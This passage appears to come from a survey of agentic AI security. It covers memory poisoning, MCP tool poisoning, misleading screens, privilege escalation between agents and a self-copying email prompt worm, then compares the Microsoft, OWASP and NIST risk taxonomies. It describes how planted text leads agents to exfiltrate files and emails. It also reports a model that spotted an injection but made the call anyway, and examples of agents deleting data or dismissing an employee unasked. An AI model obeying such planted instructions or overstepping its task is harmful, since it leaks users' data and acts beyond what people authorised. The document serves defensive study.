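*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which agents write to memory. An agent may obey a direct instruction to remember something, follow its developer's standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, summarise a long session when the context fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, known as a skill. An attacker can exploit all four without access to the memory itself. A document can change an agent's memory without asking it to remember anything, because a false but ordinary-looking fact may satisfy the standing instruction, and a claim that appears several times is more likely to survive a summary.

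Early attacks required more access. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. Many memory systems convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the new request. AgentPoison searches for a short trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it close to those of the attacker's records, so that the system retrieves them.

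*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants records in an agent's memory just by asking questions. The attacker prompts the agent to write out the desired reasoning steps, then shortens the prompt over successive questions until the stored record looks normal. Chu cites a 98.2% success rate for planting records. The attack can mislead other people only if they share a memory with the attacker.

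*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controls only a document that the user shows to an assistant. The researchers made 700 pairs, each matching a realistic text, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory to plant. The false memory concerned conversation in 500 pairs (for example, a preference for a brand of drink) and actions in the other 200 (for example, where to send files). The researchers then started new sessions without the document and gave the assistants tasks related or unrelated to the false memory. They tested these later stages separately so that even a model that rarely saved false memories faced enough of them for a fair test.

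| Stage | Memories about conversation | Memories about actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves the false memory | 64.2% to 99.8% | 6.5% to 97.0% |
| The memory system retrieves it for a related task | 90% to 95% | 94% to 98% |
| It affects a related task once retrieved | 42% to 85% | 60% to 89% |
| It affects an unrelated task once retrieved | 0% to 6% | 6% to 17% |
| The whole attack succeeds on a related task | 41.0% to 73.9% | 3.0% to 66.0% |

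The ranges cover six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack worked in plain conversation, so it doesn't require the assistant to plan or take actions. Giving the assistant tools did not make the whole attack more likely to succeed, though a stolen file is worse than a biased recommendation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted an outsider's claims much better in a document than in its own notes, which shows how memory can add to the risk of prompt injection. The model saved only 6.5% of the false memories about actions, but once such a memory was in its context, the memory affected 60% of related tasks.

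These rates may overstate the danger to an agent's long-term users. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile instruction in a tool result and tracked its effect on later tasks in five memory systems. When memory started empty, instructions optimised for each system affected between 9.3% and 46.3% of later tasks of the same kind. In a test that mixed several kinds of work, having about 50 earlier conversations in memory reduced the effect for every system, to at most 5.3% of later tasks. The harmless memories competed with the hostile one for retrieval. With one system, though, the agent still carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of runs.

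Where an agent keeps its notes also affects whether an attack succeeds. Xie and colleagues ran 486 test cases on five models, and 41.9% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish. Poisoned text always came back if it was in a file that the agent loaded at the start of every session, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. Planting a false fact worked 73.6% of the time. Changing how the agent chose between options worked in only 6.8% of attempts, because the planted preference had to override criteria the agent already had. The best of four prompt injection filters flagged only 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 36.2% when it returned from memory.

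Ordinary software also faces delayed attacks, such as stored cross-site scripting, which a website can prevent by converting special characters so that browsers display the code as text. That repair doesn't work here because a false preference has no special characters to convert and looks the same as a genuine one. The weakness comes from storage rather than agency, since a chatbot with memory can have it but a standalone model, which saves nothing, can't.

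Agency can make a poisoned memory more durable. After an agent carries out the attacker's instruction, its record of that session may enter memory as another copy of the instruction. In one of the systems Yang and colleagues tested, 40% of the retrievals of poisoned content included these later copies when the instruction was plain, and 63% did when it was optimised. They suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

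### Tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, gives agents a standard way to find and use outside tools. A tool provider supplies an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. When an agent's application connects to the server, it asks for a list of tools. As *MCPTox* (2025) explains, the server returns each tool's name and a description in ordinary language, and the application loads both into the model's context. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call.

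A tool's description can therefore contain a prompt injection. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding agent, with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files and include their contents in the call to the tool, and Cursor followed them. Cursor first asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog box did not show the call's full contents.

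In a second demonstration, the adding tool's description contained false instructions about a trusted email tool from a different server. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, although the user had named another recipient. The poisoned tool can affect the agent even if the agent never calls it. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) notes that such an attack takes effect before any tool call, and so before any check that applies to tool calls.

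In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often tool poisoning works and which part of an agent stops it. They gave each agent a harmless task, a set of legitimate file and web tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. They also connected a malicious MCP server and used a separate server to record anything that reached the attacker. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, which are ready-made code for building scaffolds, and the twelfth connected to the model directly. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a usable result.

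The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of these cases. Success usually meant the agent made a tool call containing the attacker's address or the secret. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 255 cases, or 2.8%. That figure understates the danger because, in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call and could not pass the secret on.

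Attack success rates were between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 set-ups, but rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Two had lower rates by accident, one of them because it rejects a new tool with the same name as an existing one. Protection therefore depended almost entirely on the model. Newer models were not always safer, and Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

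The closest older attack is software supply-chain compromise, in which someone puts hostile code into a component that other people install. Invariant Labs compares this to servers that change a tool's description after the user has approved it, since attackers have done the same with Python packages. The usual defence works in both cases. The application can store a digital fingerprint of the approved version and reject any version that doesn't match.

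A fingerprint does not help if the description contained an attack from the start. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner that looked for suspicious wording, hidden code and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some of the attacks it missed presented their instructions as company policy or used another language, and others were not in the description.

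Tool poisoning also differs from an ordinary supply-chain attack because it doesn't require hostile code, which a reviewer might find. The poisoned tool can be a working calculator with the attack in its documentation. A conventional program sends a remote service only what the programmer chose to send, and the service's documentation cannot make it open a private file. Willison traces the problem to the confused deputy, because the model may use its authority for anyone who can send it convincing text.

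The attack adds less if the malicious server runs on the victim's own computer, as it did in the experiment, because without a sandbox the server could probably read the secret file itself. This partly supports Microsoft's reply to Shaikh and Montaruli, who reported a related problem in its AutoGen framework. Microsoft said that the attacker must already control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Another developer, deepset, said that users should vet MCP servers like any other outside service. That advice seems too relaxed for remote servers, because an ordinary outside service can't direct its customer's other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected them all.

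Many other problems with tools are conventional. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) classifies flaws that let attackers run code through MCP under existing categories of software weakness. Goel argues in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) that many risks come from excessive permissions and ambient authority rather than new vulnerabilities. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, Goel left secrets in settings that any command on the computer could read, and the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Goel's remedy of removing the secrets from those settings would protect a conventional program just as well.

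### Screens

Some agents operate software through its graphical interface, as a person does. The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot. An attacker who controls part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a shared document, can add content that the model reads but most people would miss or ignore, like tiny or pale text or a fake dialog box.

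A misleading screen resembles two older attacks, clickjacking and adversarial images. In clickjacking, an attacker hides one web page beneath another, so that a person trying to play a video instead presses a button on a different site. An adversarial image has small changes that people don't notice but that make a neural network misread it, as in the 2017 experiments on Atari games. A misleading screen combines features of both, because the person and the model see different things and the model's reading determines where the click goes. Watching the agent work is a weak safeguard because a supervisor may see the wrong click but not the text that caused it.

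Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, suggest that graphical interfaces can be much harder to defend than a restricted coding environment. The two settings also differed in their tasks and available actions, so the screenshots may not explain the whole gap.

Screenshots remove information that a defence could use. A browser tracks which website supplied each part of a page and stops one site from reading another's data. In a screenshot, an advertisement and a genuine browser warning are both only pixels, so the scaffold can't easily label one as less trustworthy, and the model has to tell them apart by appearance. A fake warning can fool a person too, but few people would follow an advertisement's instructions to start an unrelated task.

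Attackers can sometimes trigger a browser agent's actions without deceiving the model. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Another extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

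The extension accepted the forged click because of an ordinary programming error. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced a click, but the extension's developers did not check. A conventional extension with the same access and the same error would have exposed the same data.

Misleading on-screen content is more plausibly a new risk when agents are compared with ordinary software than with standalone models that accept images. A program that clicks at fixed positions may press the wrong button if the layout changes, but text on the screen cannot give it another task. Agents inherit the weakness from the standalone model, which can misread the same screenshot when asked to describe it, although a wrong description does less harm than a wrong click.

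### Other agents

Developers often divide a large task among several agents with different permissions. One agent might read public web pages while another makes payments. An attacker who hijacks the web agent could make it tell the payment agent that the user has approved a transfer. If the payment agent accepts the claim, the attacker can send money even though the web agent has no permission to make payments. This is a form of privilege escalation, which means obtaining permissions beyond those originally granted.

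Conventional services deal with false claims of authority by requiring a signed credential. Agents can use credentials too, and the payment agent should reject an unsigned claim of approval. But a signature shows only who sent a message, and a genuine agent may pass on an attacker's words. This happened in the test of CaMeL described earlier, where the remedy was to make the agents send instructions and data separately.

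Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks aimed at passing instructions between agents succeeded in 16 of 120 cases (13.3%), about half the rate for ordinary poisoned descriptions. Simple claims of authority in tool data worked only 3.3% of the time. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compulsory compliance step worked 66.0% of the time, though the change of language may explain part of this. Models may be more likely to follow a plausible procedure than a claim of authority. The study included little real delegation, so it can't show how often attacks that pass instructions between agents would succeed in a large system.

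Delegation also makes human approval less reliable. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe an approval screen that shows the first agent's general aim but not that a second agent will make a payment and a third will change financial records. They list 193 threats, which they present as distinct from those of single AI models. They drew up the list with a generative AI system instructed to explain why each threat was distinct, and an expert then reviewed the results. The list's length is therefore weak evidence that the threats are distinct.

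An attacker can write a prompt that spreads between agents by itself. Greshake's group built a simple version in 2023, and Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi later developed the idea into Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt that tells an AI model to copy the prompt into its output. The recipient's email assistant saves the message in a searchable store. When the assistant later drafts a reply to someone else, it may retrieve the message, follow the prompt and include a copy in the reply, along with private information. The next person's assistant then saves that reply. Shaikh and Montaruli cite this work as evidence that injections can pass from one agent to another without anyone clicking anything.

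*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such threats need separate study because they do not follow directly from the weaknesses of single agents. The way a worm spreads partly supports this. A worm keeps spreading only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infected assistant emails 20 people, 10% of them use a similar assistant, and the prompt has a 20% chance of working on each. The average is 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4 new infections, so the outbreak dies out. If half of the recipients used such an assistant, the average would be 2 and the worm would spread, even though no assistant had become weaker. Making each assistant more resistant could still stop it, since a 2% success rate would bring the average down to 0.2.

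The same arithmetic applies to conventional worms, so this collective effect is not new, but the way to stop the spread is different. The Morris worm used flaws in particular Unix programs, which their developers could repair. Later email viruses spread through macros, which are small programs inside Word documents. Microsoft could block macros and still display the text. A self-spreading prompt spreads through the text itself, so blocking it would mean blocking part of the message. A standalone model may copy such a prompt into its answer, but the prompt goes no further unless someone sends it on.

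### Text that is both data and instruction

Most of the older attacks involve code, which defences can recognise by its form. Prompt injection needs only ordinary sentences, and in an agent their role can change as they move between components. The same sentence may be data when a mail tool returns it, a preference when the agent saves it, part of a tool call a week later, and a request when another agent receives it. It can be correctly formatted at each step, so format checks can miss it.

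*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this can happen between apps connected to ChatGPT. One app adds a message to the conversation through an official function available to every connected app. The message stays in the shared context and can affect what a different, harmless app does later. The paper compares this to DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false entry in a shared record of internet addresses to misdirect later visitors. A planted message could influence anything the connected apps can do, whereas a false address can only send people to the wrong place.

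A defence has to track where each piece of text came from, even after an agent has summarised it or passed it on. CaMeL does this within one task. Tracking sources is harder in long-term memory, because a summary may combine statements from the user and a stranger in one sentence. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to trace the origin of stored entries.

### What works without planning

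Much of this exposure comes from storage or from a connection to other systems, and simpler products share it.

| Attack | A simple system in which it can work | What an action loop adds |
|---|---|---|
| False memory | A chatbot that saves and retrieves notes | The model can act on the note and save further copies |
| Poisoned tool description | A model that makes a single tool call, such as sending one email | The model can find a secret first and then send it |
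| Misleading screen | A model that describes a screenshot | The model can click, and then respond to the new screen |
| False authority | Two models in a fixed sequence, the second with more permissions | The first model can choose which agent to ask and try again after a refusal |
| Self-spreading prompt | An email assistant that always retrieves, drafts and sends in that order | The model can look for new recipients |

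A company that gives a customer-service chatbot a lasting memory takes on some of the risks that vendors call agentic, even if the chatbot never plans anything. Removing an agent's ability to plan would leave those risks in place if the agent kept its memory.

Skills depend more on agency, because the agent writes them from its own completed tasks. Dash and colleagues argue that an attacker who influences one task can insert a hostile step into the resulting skill. If the agent revises its skills automatically, it may treat each run without an error as confirmation and build later versions around the hostile step. A chatbot that stores only facts has no such process. The nearest conventional equivalent may be a bad line in a script that colleagues keep copying and extending, but a person makes each copy and could notice the line.

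## 2025 to 2026: how the security industry defined agentic risk

While researchers tested attacks on memory, tools, screens and groups of agents, security organisations began sorting the same attacks into official lists. To do this, they had to decide what makes a risk "agentic". Microsoft, the security non-profit OWASP and the US standards institute NIST used different definitions, so an attack can be classed as new in one document but not in another.

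### Microsoft's first taxonomy

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), a classification of the ways agents fail. The taxonomy draws on the team's tests, discussions across the company and interviews with outside developers. It starts from a World Economic Forum definition of agentic systems as autonomous systems that sense and act on their environment to achieve goals, which resembles the AI textbook definition of the 1990s. It lists five abilities, of which most agentic systems have some or all: autonomy, observing an environment, changing it, memory and collaboration with other agents.

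Microsoft classes 10 of the 27 failure modes in its taxonomy of agentic AI as "novel" and 17 as "existing". A novel failure is unique to agentic AI and has not been observed in non-agentic generative AI. An existing failure also occurs in other AI systems but is more likely or more harmful in agents. The taxonomy also separates security failures, which damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society.

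| Class | Failure mode | Example from the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, security | Agent impersonation | An attacker adds a second agent named "security_agent", and the system sends work to it instead of the real one |
| Novel, security | Multi-agent jailbreak | A prompt that looks harmless makes one agent output a complete jailbreak, which the next agent follows |
| Novel, safety | Unsafe priorities | An agent told to add entries to a database runs short of space and deletes the old entries |
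| Existing, security | Memory poisoning | An attacker plants a note telling the agent to copy every email to an outside address |
| Existing, security | Excessive agency | A manager asks for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent dismisses the employee |
| Existing, safety | Misinterpretation | A user says "get rid of it" about one record, and the agent deletes the whole table |

Under this rule, indirect prompt injection is an existing failure because chatbots that read documents already had it. The rule does not count problems found in ordinary software, and several of the novel failures resemble such problems. Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures to occur in multi-agent systems. The impersonation example works because the system finds a component by its name without checking its identity, which is an old mistake in computer networks. In another example,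 an attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus and has them all vote the same way. Network researchers call this a Sybil attack and have studied it since the early 2000s. The multi-agent jailbreak is more plausibly new, because the agents themselves write the hostile text after the attacker's prompt has passed the filter.

The line between safety and security is also uncertain. Microsoft classifies the agent that deletes old database entries as a safety failure, although deleting data would normally count as a loss of integrity or availability. It lists the agent that dismisses an employee under security, even though neither case involves an attacker.

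Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that agents inherit the failures of the models inside them, but they left those failures out unless agency added something. The figure of ten in 27 therefore doesn't show what share of an agent's risks is new.

Their one detailed experiment concerned memory poisoning, an existing failure. They built an email assistant on GPT-4o that could decide what to remember. An attacker's email asked a plausible question about documentation and told the assistant to forward all its future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then sent ten ordinary emails about code. The assistant forwarded its reply to the attacker in four cases. In the other six, the attack failed because the assistant had not checked its memory. When the researchers changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory before replying, the attack's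 success rate rose above 80%.

Ten emails are too few for a precise rate, but the reason for the increase is clear enough. A developer might make the same change to improve the assistant's answers, which would also make any planted note more effective. This resembles the mistake at Tymshare, where a permission the compiler needed for its statistics exposed the billing file.

### A year of red teaming

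Microsoft released version 2 of its taxonomy in June 2026, adding seven categories. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision: the rapid spread of open-source agents such as OpenClaw, the growing number of flaws in MCP software, the arrival of screen-operating agents in real products, and twelve months of tests on deployed agents.

| Added category | What happens | Closest precedent |
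|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An agent loads a plugin, prompt template or tool description containing hostile instructions | Hostile code in a software package |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's aim | Prompt injection |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or wider permissions | The confused deputy |
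| Visual attack on a screen-operating agent | An image or page contains text that people miss and the model reads | Clickjacking and adversarial images |
| Session context contamination | Data introduced early in a session biases later steps | Gradual manipulation of a chatbot |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A hostile server misuses the tool protocol, for example by overriding a trusted server | Abuse of trust between connected programs |
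| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | Leaked system prompts in chatbots |

These categories overlap, so the number of categories is a poor measure of how many new risks there are. Someone who publishes a calculator tool with hostile instructions in its description could be committing supply chain compromise, MCP abuse and goal hijacking at once. Microsoft explicitly calls only the supply chain category a novel failure mode. It argues that the attack surface did not exist before agents began loading third-party tool descriptions written in ordinary language, and that the attack changes an agent's behaviour without altering any program. Microsoft is comparing agents with conventional software as well as with chatbots here, which goes beyond the 2025 rule. For trust escalation, Microsoft cites the confused deputy and says the difference is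 the use of language to cause the confusion.

The testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than anything else. Some sent users so many approval requests that the users stopped reading them. Others influenced whether the agent asked for approval, or divided a harmful action into small steps that did not seem to need review. In several tests, an attack that started with outside content led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no human action after the user started the agent.

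Indirect prompt injection was the testers' most reliable entry point, and they often combined it with memory poisoning. Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on learning how the agent worked, which the testers could often do just by asking it. A leaked system prompt mostly just embarrasses a chatbot's developer, but an agent's prompt may reveal which tools it has and when it asks for approval.

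The 2025 taxonomy had classified bypassed approval, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning as existing failures. None of its six novel security failures appears by name among the published findings. This suggests amplified forms of known problems caused more trouble than the predicted new ones, although the tested systems may have contained few groups of agents.

These findings show what a capable attacker could do, but not how often real attackers do it. Microsoft reports frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of systems, attempts or successes. One company's testers chose the targets and methods, and skilled testers tend to reuse techniques that have worked before. The tests also had no comparison group of chatbots or conventional programs with similar access, so they can't separate the effect of agency from the effect of weak permissions.

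Most of the recommended remedies adapt established ones. Microsoft wants companies to keep an inventory of every component an agent uses, lock the versions of tool descriptions, and give agents credentials that other systems can check. Its advice on approvals is more specific to agents. It says the approval screen should describe the actual tool calls, because a description written by the agent may be misleading.

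### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in different kinds of software. OWASP (2025) released its list for "agentic applications" on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that "once AI began taking actions, the nature of security changed forever."

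The comparison below shows how much changed from OWASP's existing list for applications built on language models. It uses the 2025 edition of that list and the definitions of both lists in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

| Agentic list | Closest entry for language models | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection | Renamed after its effect on the agent's aims |
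| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | Excessive agency | Narrowed to harmful uses of legitimate tools |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency, in part | Enlarged to cover credentials that pass between agents |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Enlarged to cover tools and agents loaded during a task |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling | Enlarged to cover agents that run the code they write |
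| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Enlarged to cover saved notes and the current context |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | None | New to the list |
| 8. Cascading failures | None | New to the list |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Misinformation | Enlarged to cover false assurances that lead people to approve harmful actions |
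| 10. Rogue agents | None, though excessive agency covers some cases | New to the list |

Seven of the ten entries therefore continue something from the earlier list. Three language-model risks have no separate entry on the agentic list, although agents still have them: disclosure of sensitive information, leakage of system prompts and unbounded consumption of computing resources. Microsoft's 2026 revision treats prompt leakage as more serious in agents than in chatbots.

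Insecure communication between agents is the most familiar of the three new entries from earlier security work. It covers missing encryption, missing authentication and replayed messages. NIST's 1999 report on mobile agents had already discussed impersonation and replay. Cascading failures also have conventional counterparts. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. A chain of ordinary security programs could do the same after a false alarm. Agents add another source of false alarms, since a model can invent a threat or be misled by planted text that describes one. Rogue agents have the strongest claim to being new, although the category combines several different things.

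An earlier edition of OWASP's list for language models already covered excessive agency in its entry *LLM08*, which defined it as a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected output cause damaging actions. The security vendor Fidelis Security is therefore inaccurate when it contrasts the agentic list with an original list that it says dealt with one risk, a bad response to a bad prompt. Excessive agency ranked eighth in that earlier edition, sixth in 2025 and, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, third in the edition of August 2026. The concern with agents grew gradually within the list for language models, and OWASP (2026) says the new edition cross-references the agentic list.

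Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these risks are not theoretical, and their post names a case for six of the ten entries. One of the six was a security firm's demonstration, in which hostile text on a web page led the AutoGPT agent to run an attacker's commands. The post names no case for two of the three additions, insecure communication and cascading failures.

An attack can also rank high on an OWASP list without being common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that specialists ranked prompt injection first in 2026 even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it. That ranking may be reasonable for a severe threat that victims rarely detect, but it reflects expert concern more than observed harm.

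The same people worked on several of the lists, which weakens the agreement between them as evidence. OWASP's reviewers included Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, and Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST. Bryan's team had also listed an earlier OWASP guide among its influences.

OWASP's main practical addition is a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Least privilege controls which records an agent may delete, for example, while least agency could also stop it from deciding by itself when to delete them. The two principles overlap when engineers limit autonomy by removing a permission.

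### The US consultation

In January 2026 NIST asked for evidence on the security of AI agents through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems, and asked about "novel risks" that come from using machine learning models inside agents. It described three categories:

- attacks that use hostile data, either during training, as in data poisoning, or while the model is working, as in indirect prompt injection;
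- models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates;
- models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance through specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal measure of a task in a way its designers did not intend.

NIST was comparing agents with traditional software, so its consultation listed indirect prompt injection as a novel risk. Microsoft had classified it as an existing risk nine months earlier, but the two organisations did not disagree about how the attack works. Hostile training data and backdoors can also affect a standalone model, so agency does not create these risks. The third category depends more on agency, because a model that only answers in text has few ways to delete a file or shut down a service. Anthropic's argument about uncompromised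 agents, which later incidents tested, concerns this category.

NIST opened the consultation by asking which threats are unique to agents, rather than whether any are. It also excluded general comments on chatbots and on the security of generative AI, so respondents had little reason to consider whether a problem came from agency or from the model. However, it also asked which established security guidelines were relevant and whether any were unsuitable for agents.

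Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive responses and found that respondents generally treated agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots. Respondents usually cited the combination of unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many actions taken at machine speed. Their most common recommendation, though, was to add material on agents to existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate one.

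In May 2026, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring novel threats, that these threats discourage organisations from adopting agents, and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. These conclusions are consistent if "novel" describes how attacks work and "principles" describes what defenders want to achieve.

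The agreement on novelty is weak evidence because the question was leading and respondents chose whether to answer, which people who think agents bring nothing new had less reason to do. Many respondents also sell agents or products that protect them. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended running agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Cognition's technical reason is correct, since containers on the same computer share the core of the operating system, but the advice also supports a particular way of building products.

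Companies that sell agents gain little from exaggerating the risks and frightening their customers, and they may prefer extensions of existing rules because these cost less to follow than new ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam are more concerned about what happens after NIST chooses a technical approach, since every other company would then have to build to it. They do not think any single firm can currently control the outcome, because the respondents work on so many different parts of agent systems.

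Responses from outside the industry were somewhat more cautious about applying lessons from history. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), writing for an association of more than 270 computing research organisations, say in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* that agents pose serious threats of their own, mainly because their flexible behaviour makes them hard to test and debug. But they compare the move to natural-language instructions with earlier changes in programming, such as the move from assembly code to higher-level languages. Each change created vulnerabilities where people's instructions were ambiguous, and Greenstadt and colleagues consider it unclear how far the lessons apply to agents.

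The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, called prompt injection a new method based on an old idea. It compared the attack with reflexive control, a Soviet and Russian technique of feeding opponents information that leads them to choose what the manipulator wants. The comparison describes the attacker's aim well but is less helpful for designing a defence, because a deceived opponent still weighs the false information as information, while a language model may follow it as an instruction.

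### The case that agents inherit their risks

The opposing view is that agents mostly expose access problems that organisations already had. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Caudill's comparison of agents with service accounts and Goel's experiment with exposed secrets support a similar conclusion.

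The argument for this view is that an agent can only do what its credentials allow. Someone in the organisation granted those permissions, often to an employee or another program before the agent arrived, so anyone who held the same credentials could already have done the same damage. If this is right, the best response is to remove excessive permissions, and a special programme for agentic security may distract from that work.

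The argument explains what damage is possible better than how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 employees can open a misfiled salary spreadsheet, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 18%. If the company installs an assistant that searches every file an employee can open, the first person who asks about pay may see the spreadsheet. Nobody's permissions have changed, but the mistake in them is now much more likely to expose salaries. Correcting the permissions would still solve the problem, so the example supports Cosgrove's remedy.

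Other cases are harder to explain as inherited access. An email agent needs to read messages from strangers and send replies, so a company can't remove either permission without making the agent useless. The risk comes from who can influence how the agent uses those permissions.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears in the headlines. Cosgrove accepts that agents amplify risks, and Microsoft classifies most of its original failure modes as amplified risks. The practical question is how much exposure would remain after an organisation corrected its permissions, which neither the lists nor the consultation measured.

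### What the industry means by "agentic"

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines agency as something a developer grants to a system, mainly the ability to call functions or connect to other systems. It traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Microsoft adds memory and collaboration. By this definition, an engineer can make a system less agentic by deleting a tool or revoking a password, without changing the model.

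The industry's notion of agency is closest to the weak notion from the 1990s, but it adds permissions and sometimes requires less initiative. A program can meet the weak notion without access to anything valuable. Microsoft's examples of agentic systems include ones that follow a path of actions set by the user, which would barely count as pro-active under the weak notion. Almost nothing from the strong notion appears in the industry's lists.

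Some researchers consider the new vocabulary a step backwards. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic: Are We Reinventing the Wheel?* (2025), the computer scientist Vicente Botti argues that "agentic AI" is often a fashionable name for AI agents, and that people who use it overlook decades of work on how agents communicate, negotiate and decide whom to trust. That work is relevant to the OWASP entries on false messages and misplaced trust, but it would need adapting because much of the early literature assumed that agents were honest and had compatible goals.

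Brinnae Bent goes further in *The Term "Agent" Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), proposing minimum requirements for calling a system an agent and five scales for describing each system: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, complexity of goals, and coherence over time. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum argue that current systems need explicit models of reasoning, cooperation and governance, and that research on multi-agent systems can supply them. A security team could compare an explicit record of an agent's commitments with what the agent did. A language model's written plan is less reliable for this purpose because the model may not act on it.

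Two papers from 2023 had already treated agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, identifies four characteristics that make a system more agentic: pursuing a goal without detailed instructions on how to reach it, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as though it were designed to achieve a particular objective, and planning over a long period. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, also uses four: the complexity of the system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its ability to adapt to unexpected situations, and how far it can work without supervision.

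| Account | Main properties | Would an extra password make a system more agentic? |
|---|---|---|
| Security industry | Tools, permissions, autonomy, lasting memory | Yes, if it gives the system more permissions |
| Weak notion | Autonomy, social ability, reactivity, pro-activeness | No |
| Strong notion | Beliefs, desires and intentions | No |
| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions for the outcomes they bring | No |
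| Chan and colleagues | Underspecified tasks, direct impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Only if it removes a person from between the system and its effects |
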